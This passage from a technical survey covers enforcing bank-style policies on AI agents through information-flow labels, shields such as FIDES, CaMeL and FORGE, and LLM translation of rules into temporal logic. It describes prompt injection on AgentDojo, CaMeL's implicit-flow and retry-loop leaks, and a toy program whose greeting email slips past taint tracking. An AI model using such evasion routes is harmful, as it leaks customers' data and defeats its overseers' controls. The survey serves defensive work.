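The email is ordinary customer service if the figure comes from Ana's own account, but the same call with the same arguments breaks R4 if the figure comes from the account of another customer, Ben. The email contains neither Ben's name nor his account number, so the shield can't detect the violation by scanning for them and has to track where the text came from.

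### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, a strict definition of confidentiality. SRI, the research institute that developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with a second if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For R4, this means Ben's records must not influence anything Ana sees.

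We can test an agent against this definition by running it twice. Both times, Ana asks whether her transfer to Ben arrived, and the agent looks at Ben's account to find out. The runs differ only in Ben's balance. The table shows how two agents reply.

| | Ben has $90 | Ben has $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discreet agent | "It arrived." | "It arrived." |
| Indiscreet agent | "It arrived, and just in time." | "It arrived." |

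The discreet agent gives the same reply in both runs, so Ana learns nothing about Ben's balance. The indiscreet agent's replies differ, so if Ana knows how it behaves, she can infer even from a plain "It arrived" that Ben isn't short of money.

When Ben has $9,000, however, the two agents produce identical traces. A formula evaluated on one trace at a time must accept both or reject both, although only one of the agents leaks. Noninterference is therefore a property of a set of traces compared with each other, and no list of acceptable traces can define it.

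LTL has this limitation because its formulas refer to a single trace. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, describe an extension, HyperLTL, that can refer to several traces at once. In that style, noninterference for Ben's balance becomes:

∀π ∀π′ (same(π, π′) → G (seen(π) = seen(π′)))

Here π and π′ are any two traces, same(π, π′) is true if they start from identical conditions except for Ben's balance, and seen(π) is what Ana receives at the current step of π. A language model can give different replies to identical inputs, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a probabilistic version of noninterference.

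A shield observes only the current run, so it can't make this comparison directly. Noninterference can also be stricter than the bank wants. If it covered Ben's whole account, the discreet agent would violate it too, because "It arrived" depends on a payment into that account.

### Labelling data and checking it at the exit

Practical systems approximate noninterference by tracking where data goes during a single run. They attach a label to each piece of data and copy that label to whatever the agent derives from the data. A label that marks data as coming from a secret or untrusted source is called taint.

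FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, can use the set of people allowed to read the data as its label. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, so the new label is the intersection of the two sets:

{Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

The bank could enforce R4 this way in three steps.

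1. Label the sources. The tool that reads accounts labels each record with its permitted readers. R4 doesn't mention bank staff, so the owner has to decide whether they belong in the set. The same goes for a customer's AI assistant.
2. Propagate the labels through the model's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it. Nobody can reliably work out which parts of the context influenced a given sentence, so everything the model writes gets the combined label of the whole context.
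3. Check the label at the sending tool. The shield allows an email only if every recipient is in the label's set of readers.

The table follows Ana's session through these steps.

| Step | Agent's action | Readers of the new data | Readers of anything the agent then writes | Can it email Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the public fee list | Anyone | Anyone | Yes |
| 2 | Reads Ana's account | Ana, staff | Ana, staff | Yes |
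| 3 | Reads Ben's account to look for the transfer | Ben, staff | Staff | **No** |
| 4 | Writes an email giving the branch's opening hours | Staff | Staff | **No** |

The shield blocks the email at step 4 even though the email contains nothing about Ben. After reading Ben's record once, the agent can't write to Ana again in that context, even about her own account.

Taint also has to persist across sessions if the agent has a memory. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people but keeps one memory for all of them. If the bank's agent saved a note about Ben without its label, a later session with Ana could load the note as if anyone were allowed to read it.

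### What labels miss

Labels follow data that the agent copies or transforms, but an agent can also reveal a secret through its choice of actions. Consider this program:

```
poor = True
rich = True
if ben.balance > 5000: poor = False
if poor: rich = False
if rich: send_email("ana@example.com", "Hello!")
```

If Ben has more than $5,000, the program sets `poor` to False and taints it. It then skips the next assignment, so `rich` stays True and untainted. Because neither the condition nor the greeting is tainted, the shield lets the email through. If Ben has less, `rich` becomes False and Ana gets no email. Ana can therefore tell whether Ben has more than $5,000 by whether the greeting arrives.

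Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, a system in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. CaMeL does block the simpler version, which sends the email directly inside the balance test. They also found a leak in the loop that restarts a program after a failure. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the outcome then reveals one bit of it. The label tracking doesn't cover the loop, so an attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

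Costa and colleagues accept some leaks of this kind. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. They argue that the stronger property, noninterference, would in effect forbid any call with publicly visible results once the agent had read a secret. For a bank, explicit secrecy seems a reasonable compromise as long as callers can't write the agent's programs or see its tool calls.

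Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the theorem with a proof assistant. Like nearly all such guarantees, the guarantee does not cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

NeuroTaint, the tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), is designed to detect such influence. It detected 37 of 40 test cases in which data affected an action only through the agent's decisions. That is useful for an audit, but three misses are too many to guarantee confidentiality.

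### Working after a tainted read

Keeping customers' data in separate contexts avoids much of the over-blocking. Most simply, the bank starts a fresh context for each customer, so Ben's record never enters Ana's conversation. FIDES is more flexible because it can separate data within one task. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then send Ben his statement by writing `send_email(to: Ben, body: #statement_0)` without reading it. The label stays with the content, so the shield would still block the same variable in an email to Ana.

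A variable doesn't help when the agent needs to know what the data contains. To answer Ana, the agent has to know whether her transfer arrived. FIDES can pass the question to a second model that has no tools and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The answer's label records its source and type, so a policy can release a single yes or no while blocking free text.

But a single yes-or-no answer can reveal the whole secret, as with "Is Ben overdrawn?". Answers can also be combined, and twenty are enough to find any balance up to $1 million to the nearest dollar. A rule that releases every yes-or-no answer would therefore be unsafe, and the bank would have to approve particular questions instead.

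Authorised release, also called declassification, is a deliberate exception in which an authority lets protected data out. In *APPA* (2026), the authority can be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or another model. Each approval covers one exact call, so the agent can't reuse approval for one email to send a different one. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly limits each release to a single use and ties it to specific content and a specific destination. Neither design relaxes the labels for the rest of the session.

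*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses ordinary trusted code to control what is released. A model may propose a value for release, but the code checks it and issues only a narrow result, such as a time interval or an approval number. For Ana's question, the bank could write a function that takes the reference number of her own transfer and returns "arrived" or "not arrived". The programmer decides once what the function may reveal, and the agent can't use it to look up Ben's balance.

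Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, considered letting their agent, Prudentia, ask a person to declassify data for general use. They decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Prudentia instead asks for approval of each call that would break the policy. It does let people vouch for untrusted data in general, so approving an emailed to-do list once can replace ten approvals for its ten tasks. The difference makes sense because an approved list is as trustworthy for the tenth task as for the first, whereas Ben's balance may be fine to send to Ben's accountant and wrong to send to Ana.

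### How much work the agents still complete

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Its attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in data that the agent reads. For example, a bill might contain an instruction to send money to the attacker. Systems defend against this with a second kind of label that marks data as trusted or untrusted, and block important actions once untrusted text has entered the context.

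Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The attack counts exclude cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successes. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
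| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables restores some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where the ordinary agent rarely needed a forbidden tool and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Flow control has to block these tasks because genuine and planted instructions arrive by the same route.

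CaMeL separates the work more strictly. One model plans the tool calls as a program in restricted Python without reading untrusted data directly, and another reads that data but has no tools. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system checks each call against the origin of its data. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can reveal a variable to the planning model if it accepts the resulting taint. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Their own agent, built in LLMbda with checks always on, did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

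FORGE, the shield that Palumbo and colleagues built, works with existing agents. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before a call runs, FORGE evaluates Datalog rules over this graph. A version of R4 needs three:

uses(e, c) if reads(e, c)

uses(e, c) if depends(e, f) and uses(f, c)

block(e) if emails(e, r) and uses(e, c) and r ≠ c

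The first two rules find every event e that draws on customer c's records, directly or through other events. The third blocks any such event that is an email to a recipient r other than c. Palumbo and colleagues' example policy is looser. It blocks an outgoing email only if the email depends on both secret data and untrusted input, so it would not stop an agent that sent Ben's balance to Ana by mistake, with no attacker involved.

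They compared several defences on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. In every row of the table, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with FIDES's flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
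| FORGE with its own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's own policy completes nearly twice as many tasks as FIDES's because it can allow a call even after the agent has read untrusted text. It checks whether the user requested the call's effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source.

The 33.2% probably understates what FIDES can do, because Palumbo and colleagues ran its policy with AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the hidden variables that FIDES relies on. With its own planner and the same model, FIDES averaged about 50% across the four groups of tasks in the earlier test. Kolluri and colleagues add that such comparisons give the protected agent no human help, although companies often have people approve an unprotected agent's important actions. Without human help, Prudentia, whose planner takes the policy into account, completed up to 9% more tasks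 than FIDES.

The few attacks that got past FORGE's policy mostly changed the text of the agent's final reply, which did not pass through the shield in this test. When Palumbo and colleagues counted only attacks whose forbidden calls ran or that otherwise succeeded, the attack success rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. To enforce R4, the bank must also send final replies through the shield, treating the chat window as a sending tool.

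None of these percentages is a good estimate of how much less useful R4 would make the bank's agent. They mainly measure protection against hijacking, and Costa and colleagues created no variables for confidential data in their tests. Most requests to a bank concern only the caller's own accounts, so the loss of usefulness would probably be smaller if each customer had a separate context.

### Contextual integrity

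The rule "r ≠ c" captures R4's wording, but that wording is too broad. It forbids the agent from discussing a joint account with the second holder if the system lists only one customer as the owner. It also forbids the agent from sending Ben's records to his accountant, even when Ben asks it to.

The translator can get more detail from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. According to *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information and a transmission principle (the condition under which the information may flow). Ben can properly tell the bank his income for a loan application, but the bank should not pass that figure to his landlord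 unless Ben agrees.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed these norms in temporal logic. A norm can permit or forbid a flow, and its condition can refer to past and future actions. They used the logic to express privacy rules from three US laws: HIPAA on health records, COPPA on children's data online and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial institutions.

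One clause of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires a financial institution to notify customers if it shares their non-public information with unaffiliated companies. The notice may come before or after the sharing. In simplified form, with ∨ for "or":

G (share(c) → (O notify(c) ∨ F notify(c)))

Here share(c) is true when the institution sends such information about customer c to an unaffiliated company. If the notice has already gone out, a shield can detect it in the trace and allow the call. If not, the formula still permits the sharing as long as a notice follows, but a shield can't ensure that by blocking calls. A bank could enforce a stricter rule that requires the notice before any sharing.

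The same approach gives a better R4. Let disclose(r, c, t) be true when the agent sends recipient r information of type t about customer c, and let consent(c, r, t) be true when the customer authorises that flow:

G ∀r ∀c ∀t (disclose(r, c, t) → (r = c ∨ O consent(c, r, t)))

If Ben has agreed to share only his tax statement, his accountant can now receive that but not his card transactions. The formula still needs flow tracking to determine whose information a message contains, and a "since" operator if Ben can withdraw his consent. It also applies to only one trace at a time, so it will not catch information that the indiscreet agent reveals by staying silent.

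### What labels cannot settle

Somebody still has to decide which flows are proper. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) has an accountable authority decide in advance and record the decision in a label, which the software then applies mechanically. This makes the outcome predictable, but a person must still decide on any disclosure that nobody foresaw. A language model could instead judge each case, but the paper cites benchmarks in which models often revealed what the context forbade, and in which larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

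Labels also can't determine when information stops being about a customer. Suppose the agent tells Ana that the average balance at her branch is $4,000. The figure derives from thousands of records, so under the intersection rule only staff may read it, yet it reveals almost nothing about anyone. If the average covered only Ana and one other customer, she could work out the other's balance from her own. The bank has to decide how many records an average must cover to be safe, and then authorise the release of averages that meet that threshold.

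The opposite problem arises when a correctly labelled record contains another person's information. A note on Ana's file might read "husband Ben has lost his job". The file's label allows Ana to read it, but if Ben told the bank in confidence, showing her the note breaks R4. Even if the shield tracked the label perfectly, it would let the note through, because the label was based on whose file it was, not on whom the note was about.

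## Translating a sentence into a formula with a language model

Someone who knows temporal logic can translate R1 or R2 in a few minutes, but a long policy may contain hundreds of rules. A language model can write a formula in seconds but sometimes writes the wrong one, so translation systems use ordinary programs to restrict what the model can write and to check the result.

### R2, step by step

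Suppose the bank's agent has a `refund` tool, which takes a charge and an amount, and a `get_approval` tool, which takes a charge and returns whether a supervisor approved it. Suppose also that approvals appear only in the trace. A typical procedure has six steps, though details vary by system. The outputs shown are invented.

1. Fix the vocabulary. The translator goes through the tool schema (the list of tools with their arguments and types) and defines the atomic propositions. Here large-refund(c) is true when the agent calls `refund` for charge c with an amount above 500, and approved(c) is true when `get_approval` reports that a supervisor approved charge c.
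2. Rewrite the sentence. The model receives R2 and the two definitions, and puts R2 into a restricted English in which each phrase stands for one logical operator: "always, if large-refund(c), then once in the past supervisor-ok(c)".
3. Generate the formula. An ordinary program replaces each phrase with its operator, giving G (large-refund(c) → O supervisor-ok(c)).
4. Check syntax and types. The formula parses, but the checker finds no proposition called "supervisor-ok" in the vocabulary.
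5. Return the error. The model receives the message "unknown proposition supervisor-ok; available: large-refund, approved" and rewrites the sentence. The new formula, G (large-refund(c) → O approved(c)), passes.
6. Stop after a set number of rounds, perhaps five. If the formula still fails, the system gives the sentence to a person instead of accepting the latest draft.

Step 4 can also include logical checks. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a program to reject formulas that no trace can satisfy and formulas that every trace satisfies, since neither could be a sensible rule. But none of these checks would reject G (large-refund(c) → F approved(c)), which lets the agent pay the refund first and get approval afterwards.

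### Linking phrases to parts of the formula

Early translation programs mostly needed sentences that followed a fixed grammar. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, used language models to translate unrestricted sentences. Their system asks the model for a formula and also for a list that links parts of the formula to phrases in the sentence. For R2 the list might look like this:

| Phrase in R2 | Part of the formula |
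|---|---|
| "Refunds above $500" | large-refund(c) |
| "need" | G (… → O …) |
| "a supervisor's approval" | approved(c) |
| "of that charge" | the same c in both propositions |

The user can correct one link and ask for a new translation, which is easier than rewriting the whole formula. In one example, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G (a ∧ b), which requires both to be true all the time. Changing the link for "b holds as well" to "→ b" fixed it.

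Cosler and colleagues tested the system on 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult. Codex, an OpenAI model from that period, got 16 of them (44%) right at the first attempt. After up to three rounds of corrections, the total was 31 (86%). The person making the corrections had to recognise a wrong link and know what should replace it, so a policy owner who has never seen a temporal formula may not reach 86%.

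### What each design choice buys

Most of the evidence comes from two systems, because their developers removed one component at a time and measured the effect. Req2LTL, which Ma and colleagues built for aerospace requirements, uses GPT-4o to break a requirement into a tree. The model identifies the outermost condition first, then splits the rest until only atomic propositions remain. A program checks the tree and converts it into LTL. NeuroNL2LTL instead trains a much smaller model to write restricted English like that in step 2. The table shows the share of correct formulas.

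| Version | Req2LTL | NeuroNL2LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 27.8% |
| No intermediate form | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| Intermediate form written all at once | 58.9% | not tested |
| No check of the intermediate form | 84.8% | not tested |
| No grammar restriction | not tested | 25.3% |
| No repair of faulty output | not tested | 24.1% |
| No definitions of the propositions | not tested | 19.3% |
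| No training on the results of the checks | not tested | 18.2% |

The columns come from different test sets, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

Translating in stages helps a lot in both systems. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for a formula, it found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but often combined them incorrectly, and only 43.8% of its formulas were correct. Building the tree in stages lets the model decide one connection at a time. Asking for the whole tree in a single prompt worked worse than using no tree, so the benefit seems to come from dividing up the work rather than from the notation. NeuroNL2LTL's drop from 27.8% to 16.7% without its intermediate form slightly overstates the form's value, because removing it also removed the grammar restriction that depends on it.

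A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. At each step, the grammar restriction sets the probability of any token that would break the grammar to zero. In NeuroNL2LTL, this raised the share of outputs that parsed from 86.8% to 93.7%, but the share that were correct rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Req2LTL always produces valid syntax because a program writes the final formula, but it still translates about one requirement in nine incorrectly.

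Supplying the propositions prevents a different group of mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) let six models invent their own. The models often packed several events into one proposition, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" separately. A logic program treats them as unrelated, so both can be true at once. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest supplying the propositions in advance but have not tested this. The closest test is in NeuroNL2LTL, where removing the definitions lowered the score by 8.5 points.

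Ma and colleagues report 98.5%, but they measured whether the right propositions were present, while Newcomb and Ochoa also judged how well the models had formulated them. For an agent, supplying most of the vocabulary takes little work because the tool schema already lists the actions and their arguments. But the model can't express a distinction the vocabulary lacks, which is also a risk with the list of 85 variables that Hall and Eiers used.

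Quansah and Bonnah also use the checks in training. The model earns a reward when its output parses and passes the logical checks, minus a penalty if the output needed repair. They say this training contributes more to accuracy than anything else, but in their figures, accuracy drops more when the intermediate form is removed than when the training is. The size of the training's effect is still a little surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the formula matches the correct one.

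Repair is also useful as a warning that an output may be wrong. In NeuroNL2LTL, 18.4% of the outputs that needed repair were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that didn't. A bank could therefore have a person review any rule that took several rounds of repair, even if it eventually passed.

### Several candidates, or none

A system can also generate several formulas and compare them. Cosler and colleagues run the model three times, display the most common translation with a confidence score based on the votes, and offer the others as alternatives. Newcomb and Ochoa generated five formulas for each requirement with each model. GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of its five attempts was right for 93% of the requirements. Someone who understands the formulas still has to pick out the right one.

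Voting can miss agreement between equivalent formulas, and it can also select a wrong formula. GPT 5.2 had the best single-attempt score but was the least consistent of the six models, partly because it wrote the same rule in different forms. A vote that compares formulas as text would count these as disagreements, so the system should first group formulas that a solver can prove equivalent. The second problem is harder to fix. On one requirement, only about five of the 30 attempts were correct and four of the six models never got it right, so a majority vote would probably have chosen a wrong formula with high confidence.

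Another option is to abstain when the model seems unsure. ConformalNL2LTL, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, bases this decision on conformal prediction. The developer first runs the model on a calibration set, a collection of sentences with known translations, and uses the results to set a confidence threshold. For a new sentence x, the system keeps the set C(x) of answers that pass the threshold. The threshold is chosen so that

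P(the correct answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the developer will accept, such as 5%. If C(x) contains only one answer, the system proceeds. If it contains several, the system asks for help.

The guarantee holds on average over sentences like those in the calibration set, but not for R2 in particular. A bank would need many of its own rules already paired with formulas that experts had verified. If it had only six rules, translating them by hand would be less work.

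### What the scores count as correct

The published accuracy figures run from 28% to 97%, largely because the test sentences and the definitions of "correct" differ.

| Test | Sentences | A formula is correct if | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | 36 difficult sentences by experts | it has the meaning the expert intended | 44%, or 86% after corrections |
| Ma and colleagues, academic sets | Short sentences about circuits, navigation and office email | it matches the reference character for character | 95% to 97% |
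| Ma and colleagues, aerospace | 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems | two experts agree that it is equivalent to the reference | 88% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | A tenth of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields | a program proves it equivalent to the reference | 28% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from public software documents | it captures the requirement, as judged by hand | 63% to 83% on one attempt, depending on the model |

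The scores of an older system, NL2TL, varied widely by test, from about 96% on the academic sets to 65% on the aerospace requirements and 7% on Quansah and Bonnah's test. The academic sentences average 15 tokens, compared with 44 for the aerospace requirements, and only a tenth of them nest one condition inside another, compared with nearly two-thirds of the aerospace requirements. The academic sets also replace the atomic propositions with placeholders such as "Prop1", so the system doesn't have to work out what the sentence is about.

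The 7% is probably too pessimistic. Quansah and Bonnah's test requires the system to use the defined propositions, which NL2TL was not designed to do. They found that general-purpose models also failed mainly by using the wrong proposition names, which step 4 would catch whenever the name was not in the vocabulary. The general-purpose models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. But even for NeuroNL2LTL, 86% of outputs passed all the formal checks and only 28% were right, so more than half of them were well-formed but wrong.

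The 88% for Req2LTL doesn't cover requirements with explicit time limits. Ma and colleagues left these out because plain LTL can't express them, but a bank policy is likely to contain several. The 13 requirements that Req2LTL got wrong were all ambiguous or lacked context. One required a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", while the reference formula requires the adjustment at the next step. The phrase doesn't clearly mean either. Engineers who saw the tree as a diagram corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes.

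### Eleven of fifteen

Newcomb and Ochoa report that 11 of their 15 requirements "approached or reached perfect performance", without specifying a number of attempts. With five attempts, every model produced at least one correct formula for 12 of the requirements. With one attempt, only six requirements had an average success rate of 90% or more across the models. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a bank that can't tell a correct formula from one that only looks correct.

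The two requirements with the lowest scores were short, and both resemble rules in a usage policy. One permitted a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write that the override is permitted when neither condition holds, which leaves out the ban on overriding when either one does. The equivalent mistake for R2 would be a formula stating that refunds are permitted once a supervisor has approved them. That formula is true whatever happens to unapproved refunds, so it wouldn't block them. Under the other requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

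By contrast, a long requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened was translated correctly in all 30 attempts. Its wording closely follows the structure of an LTL formula. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that explicit structure matters more than apparent complexity, and that models have more trouble with permissions, exclusions and roles. Fifteen requirements are too few to settle this, but usage policies consist largely of these, so accuracy on a policy will probably be lower than the averages. Rewording a rule before translation may therefore help as much as switching to a better model. For example, "Make no refund above $500 unless a supervisor has already approved that charge" is closer to the formula than R2's wording, which uses "need".

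### Translating manuals for agents

The studies above used requirements for conventional software. MENTOR, the shield that Anand and colleagues built, translates manuals for AI agents, and its formulas run in an actual shield. Three language-model agents do the translation:

- The translator reads the manual and the tool schema, and writes the specification.
- The evaluator writes test traces from the manual and labels each one compliant or non-compliant.
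- The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles disputes by referring to the manual.

An ordinary program runs the specification on the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can then revise the specification or contest a label by explaining why the manual supports its reading. The evaluator reviews any contested label. The process ends when the specification matches all the labels or the system reaches its round limit.

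For R2, the evaluator might label a trace with an approved $600 refund as compliant and one with an unapproved $600 refund as non-compliant. These two traces would expose a formula that lacked the approval condition, but not one that accepted approval of any charge. Detecting the second error requires a trace in which the supervisor approves one charge and the agent refunds another. If the evaluator doesn't think of such a trace, the process ends in agreement on a wrong formula. Anand and colleagues treat agreement as evidence rather than proof, and add that ambiguous rules are a particular problem.

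The finished specification has two parts. LTL formulas cover the order of calls and the duties the agent must complete, while argument constraints cover the values in a call. In the paper's travel example, a formula requires a distance check before any booking, and a constraint allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. MENTOR's constraints can refer to earlier events, so R2 could be a constraint on the refund tool:

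amount ≤ 500 ∨ exists(approved(c))

Here exists(approved(c)) is true if an earlier step of the trace contains an approval of charge c. Each rule also links to its sentence in the manual.

When a call violates a constraint, MENTOR can use an SMT solver to find allowed arguments and suggest them to the agent. In the travel example, it suggests an economy ticket. For a blocked $600 refund, the same method could suggest refunding $500, which satisfies R2 but pays the customer too little. The bank would want it to suggest requesting approval instead.

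Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task while following the manual on all five attempts. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in four domains. The shield raised this rate in all eight combinations of model and domain. The largest gain was for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, from 34% to 61%, and the smallest was for Haiku on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%.

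These figures measure the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of the translation, because an agent can fail with a perfect specification, and a missing rule does no harm if the agent never breaks it. A test that varied only the translating model better shows how much translation matters. In one domain, Qwen3, a small open-weight agent, completed 64% of tasks on all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 had written the specification, 68% when GPT-5.5 had, and 34% when a Claude Sonnet model had. On retail tasks, the three models' specifications gave similar results.

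It is less clear that the dispute between translator and evaluator improves the rules. Anand and colleagues also used their process to write rules for another shield, AgentSpec, and compared them with rules from AgentSpec's own generator, which learns from a few test cases. The two sets were about equally effective. MENTOR's advantage over AgentSpec may therefore come mostly from its richer specification language and the guidance it gives a blocked agent.

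MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that have to talk with people.

Some shields for agents use rules that people write by hand. Anand and colleagues include Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, in this group. Agent-C has its own small language for rules about the order of calls, and converts these rules to first-order logic for an SMT solver. Writing the rules by hand is still reasonable for a policy as short as the bank's, and a model's translation could help check the handwritten formula.

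## Extracting a rule set from a whole document

When the source is a fifty-page manual instead of a single sentence stating a rule, a translator has to find the rules, work out which of the agent's tools each one governs, and gather anything on other pages that changes its meaning.

### What a document adds to a sentence

Suppose R2 is part of the bank's full operations manual, in which four passages concern refunds:

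- Page 2: "Refund" includes fee reversals and goodwill credits.
- Page 14: Refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval of that charge.
- Page 15: Supervisors must answer approval requests within 30 minutes.
- Page 31: Before 2024, staff could refund up to $1,000 without approval.

A translator given only page 14 will write a formula for R2 that covers only the `refund` tool. If the agent also has a `reverse_fee` tool, it can return an $800 fee without approval, because only page 2 connects that tool to the rule. A reviewer who compares the formula with the sentence on page 14 won't notice anything wrong.

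Page 15 contains a real rule, but it binds supervisors. If the translator reads every "must" as a limit on the agent, it may write a constraint that requires approval within 30 minutes of the request. The shield would then refuse a refund that a supervisor approved after 40 minutes, and the customer would lose the refund because of the supervisor's delay.

Page 31 only gives history, although it looks like a rule with a different limit. Manuals also contain cross-references, such as "subject to section 9", which the translator can't interpret without reading the other section. They also repeat rules, and the versions can differ. If page 40 gives the approval threshold as $400, a shield that enforces both versions will apply the stricter one, even if the bank intended the other.

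AWS advises customers to cut a document down to its rules before submitting it for translation. This removes irrelevant material, but whoever does the cutting might also remove text the rules depend on because it looks like background.

### Finding every passage that governs a tool

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the few measurements of this problem, from tests of IBM's ToolGuard on τ-bench's airline policy. ToolGuard first links passages of the policy to the tools they govern. For the cancellation tool, it should find the 24-hour cancellation window, the insurance condition and the requirement to get the customer's confirmation. It copies the exact wording of each rule and invents some requests that comply with the rule and others that violate it. A language model turns these requests into tests, writes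 a Python check, called a guard, for each tool, and revises each guard until it passes all the tests or the attempts run out.

Zwerdling and colleagues identified the correct passages for all 14 tools by hand. GPT-4o found 77% of these passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were correct. The researchers consider missing a passage worse than including a wrong one, because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one.

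Longer documents made the links less accurate. The F1 score, which accounts for both incorrect and missed links, fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added unrelated retail policies after the airline policy, and to 0.71 when they put the retail policies first. Adding irrelevant airline rules had a similar effect.

The researchers wrote 61 tests for the guards on the six tools that change data. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% of the tests on average when it worked from the handmade links, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's links. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. The researchers attributed this to invented code that kept a guard from finishing. Newer models would probably do better on both parts of the task. ToolGuard is now a beta component in Langflow, a tool for building agents, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

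*PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that a guard attached to a tool runs only when the agent proposes calling that tool, so it can't lead the agent through the earlier steps of a procedure.

### From a handbook to weighted rules

Chen, Kang and Li (*SHIELDAGENT*, 2025) built ShieldAgent for agents that use websites. It accepts government regulations and company handbooks as input and works in six steps.

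1. Extract the policies. GPT-4o copies out each policy together with its definitions, its scope and a reference to its source. This could attach page 2's definition to page 14's rule. The scope can also record that page 15 applies to supervisors, which would help keep it from becoming a limit on the agent, though the prompt tells GPT-4o to leave an unclear scope blank.
2. Translate them. GPT-4o writes an LTL formula for each rule and classifies the rule. An action rule restricts what the agent may do. A "physical" rule states a fact about the system, for example that GitLab classifies private data as "red data".
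3. Refine the rules. The model splits compound rules and rewrites vague ones, then merges duplicates. To decide which rules to rewrite first, a program measures how close each proposition's meaning is to that of the others, on the theory that specific propositions stand apart. Human experts may correct the result.
4. Group the rules by action, so that a proposal to delete data triggers only the rules relevant to deletion.
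5. Learn a weight for each rule from traces labelled safe or unsafe.
6. Check each action. A language model plans how to establish whether each proposition is true, a program evaluates the rules, and a probability calculation combines the results.

The prompt for the second step contains a mistake. It tells GPT-4o to translate "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(authorized ∧ legitimate-need) → access

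Under this formula, authorised users with a legitimate need must access the data, and nobody else is restricted. It also adds a condition about need that isn't in the sentence. The correct formula is access → authorized. The implications in the GitLab rules that Chen and colleagues publish run in the right direction, so the bad example evidently didn't introduce this error into every translation.

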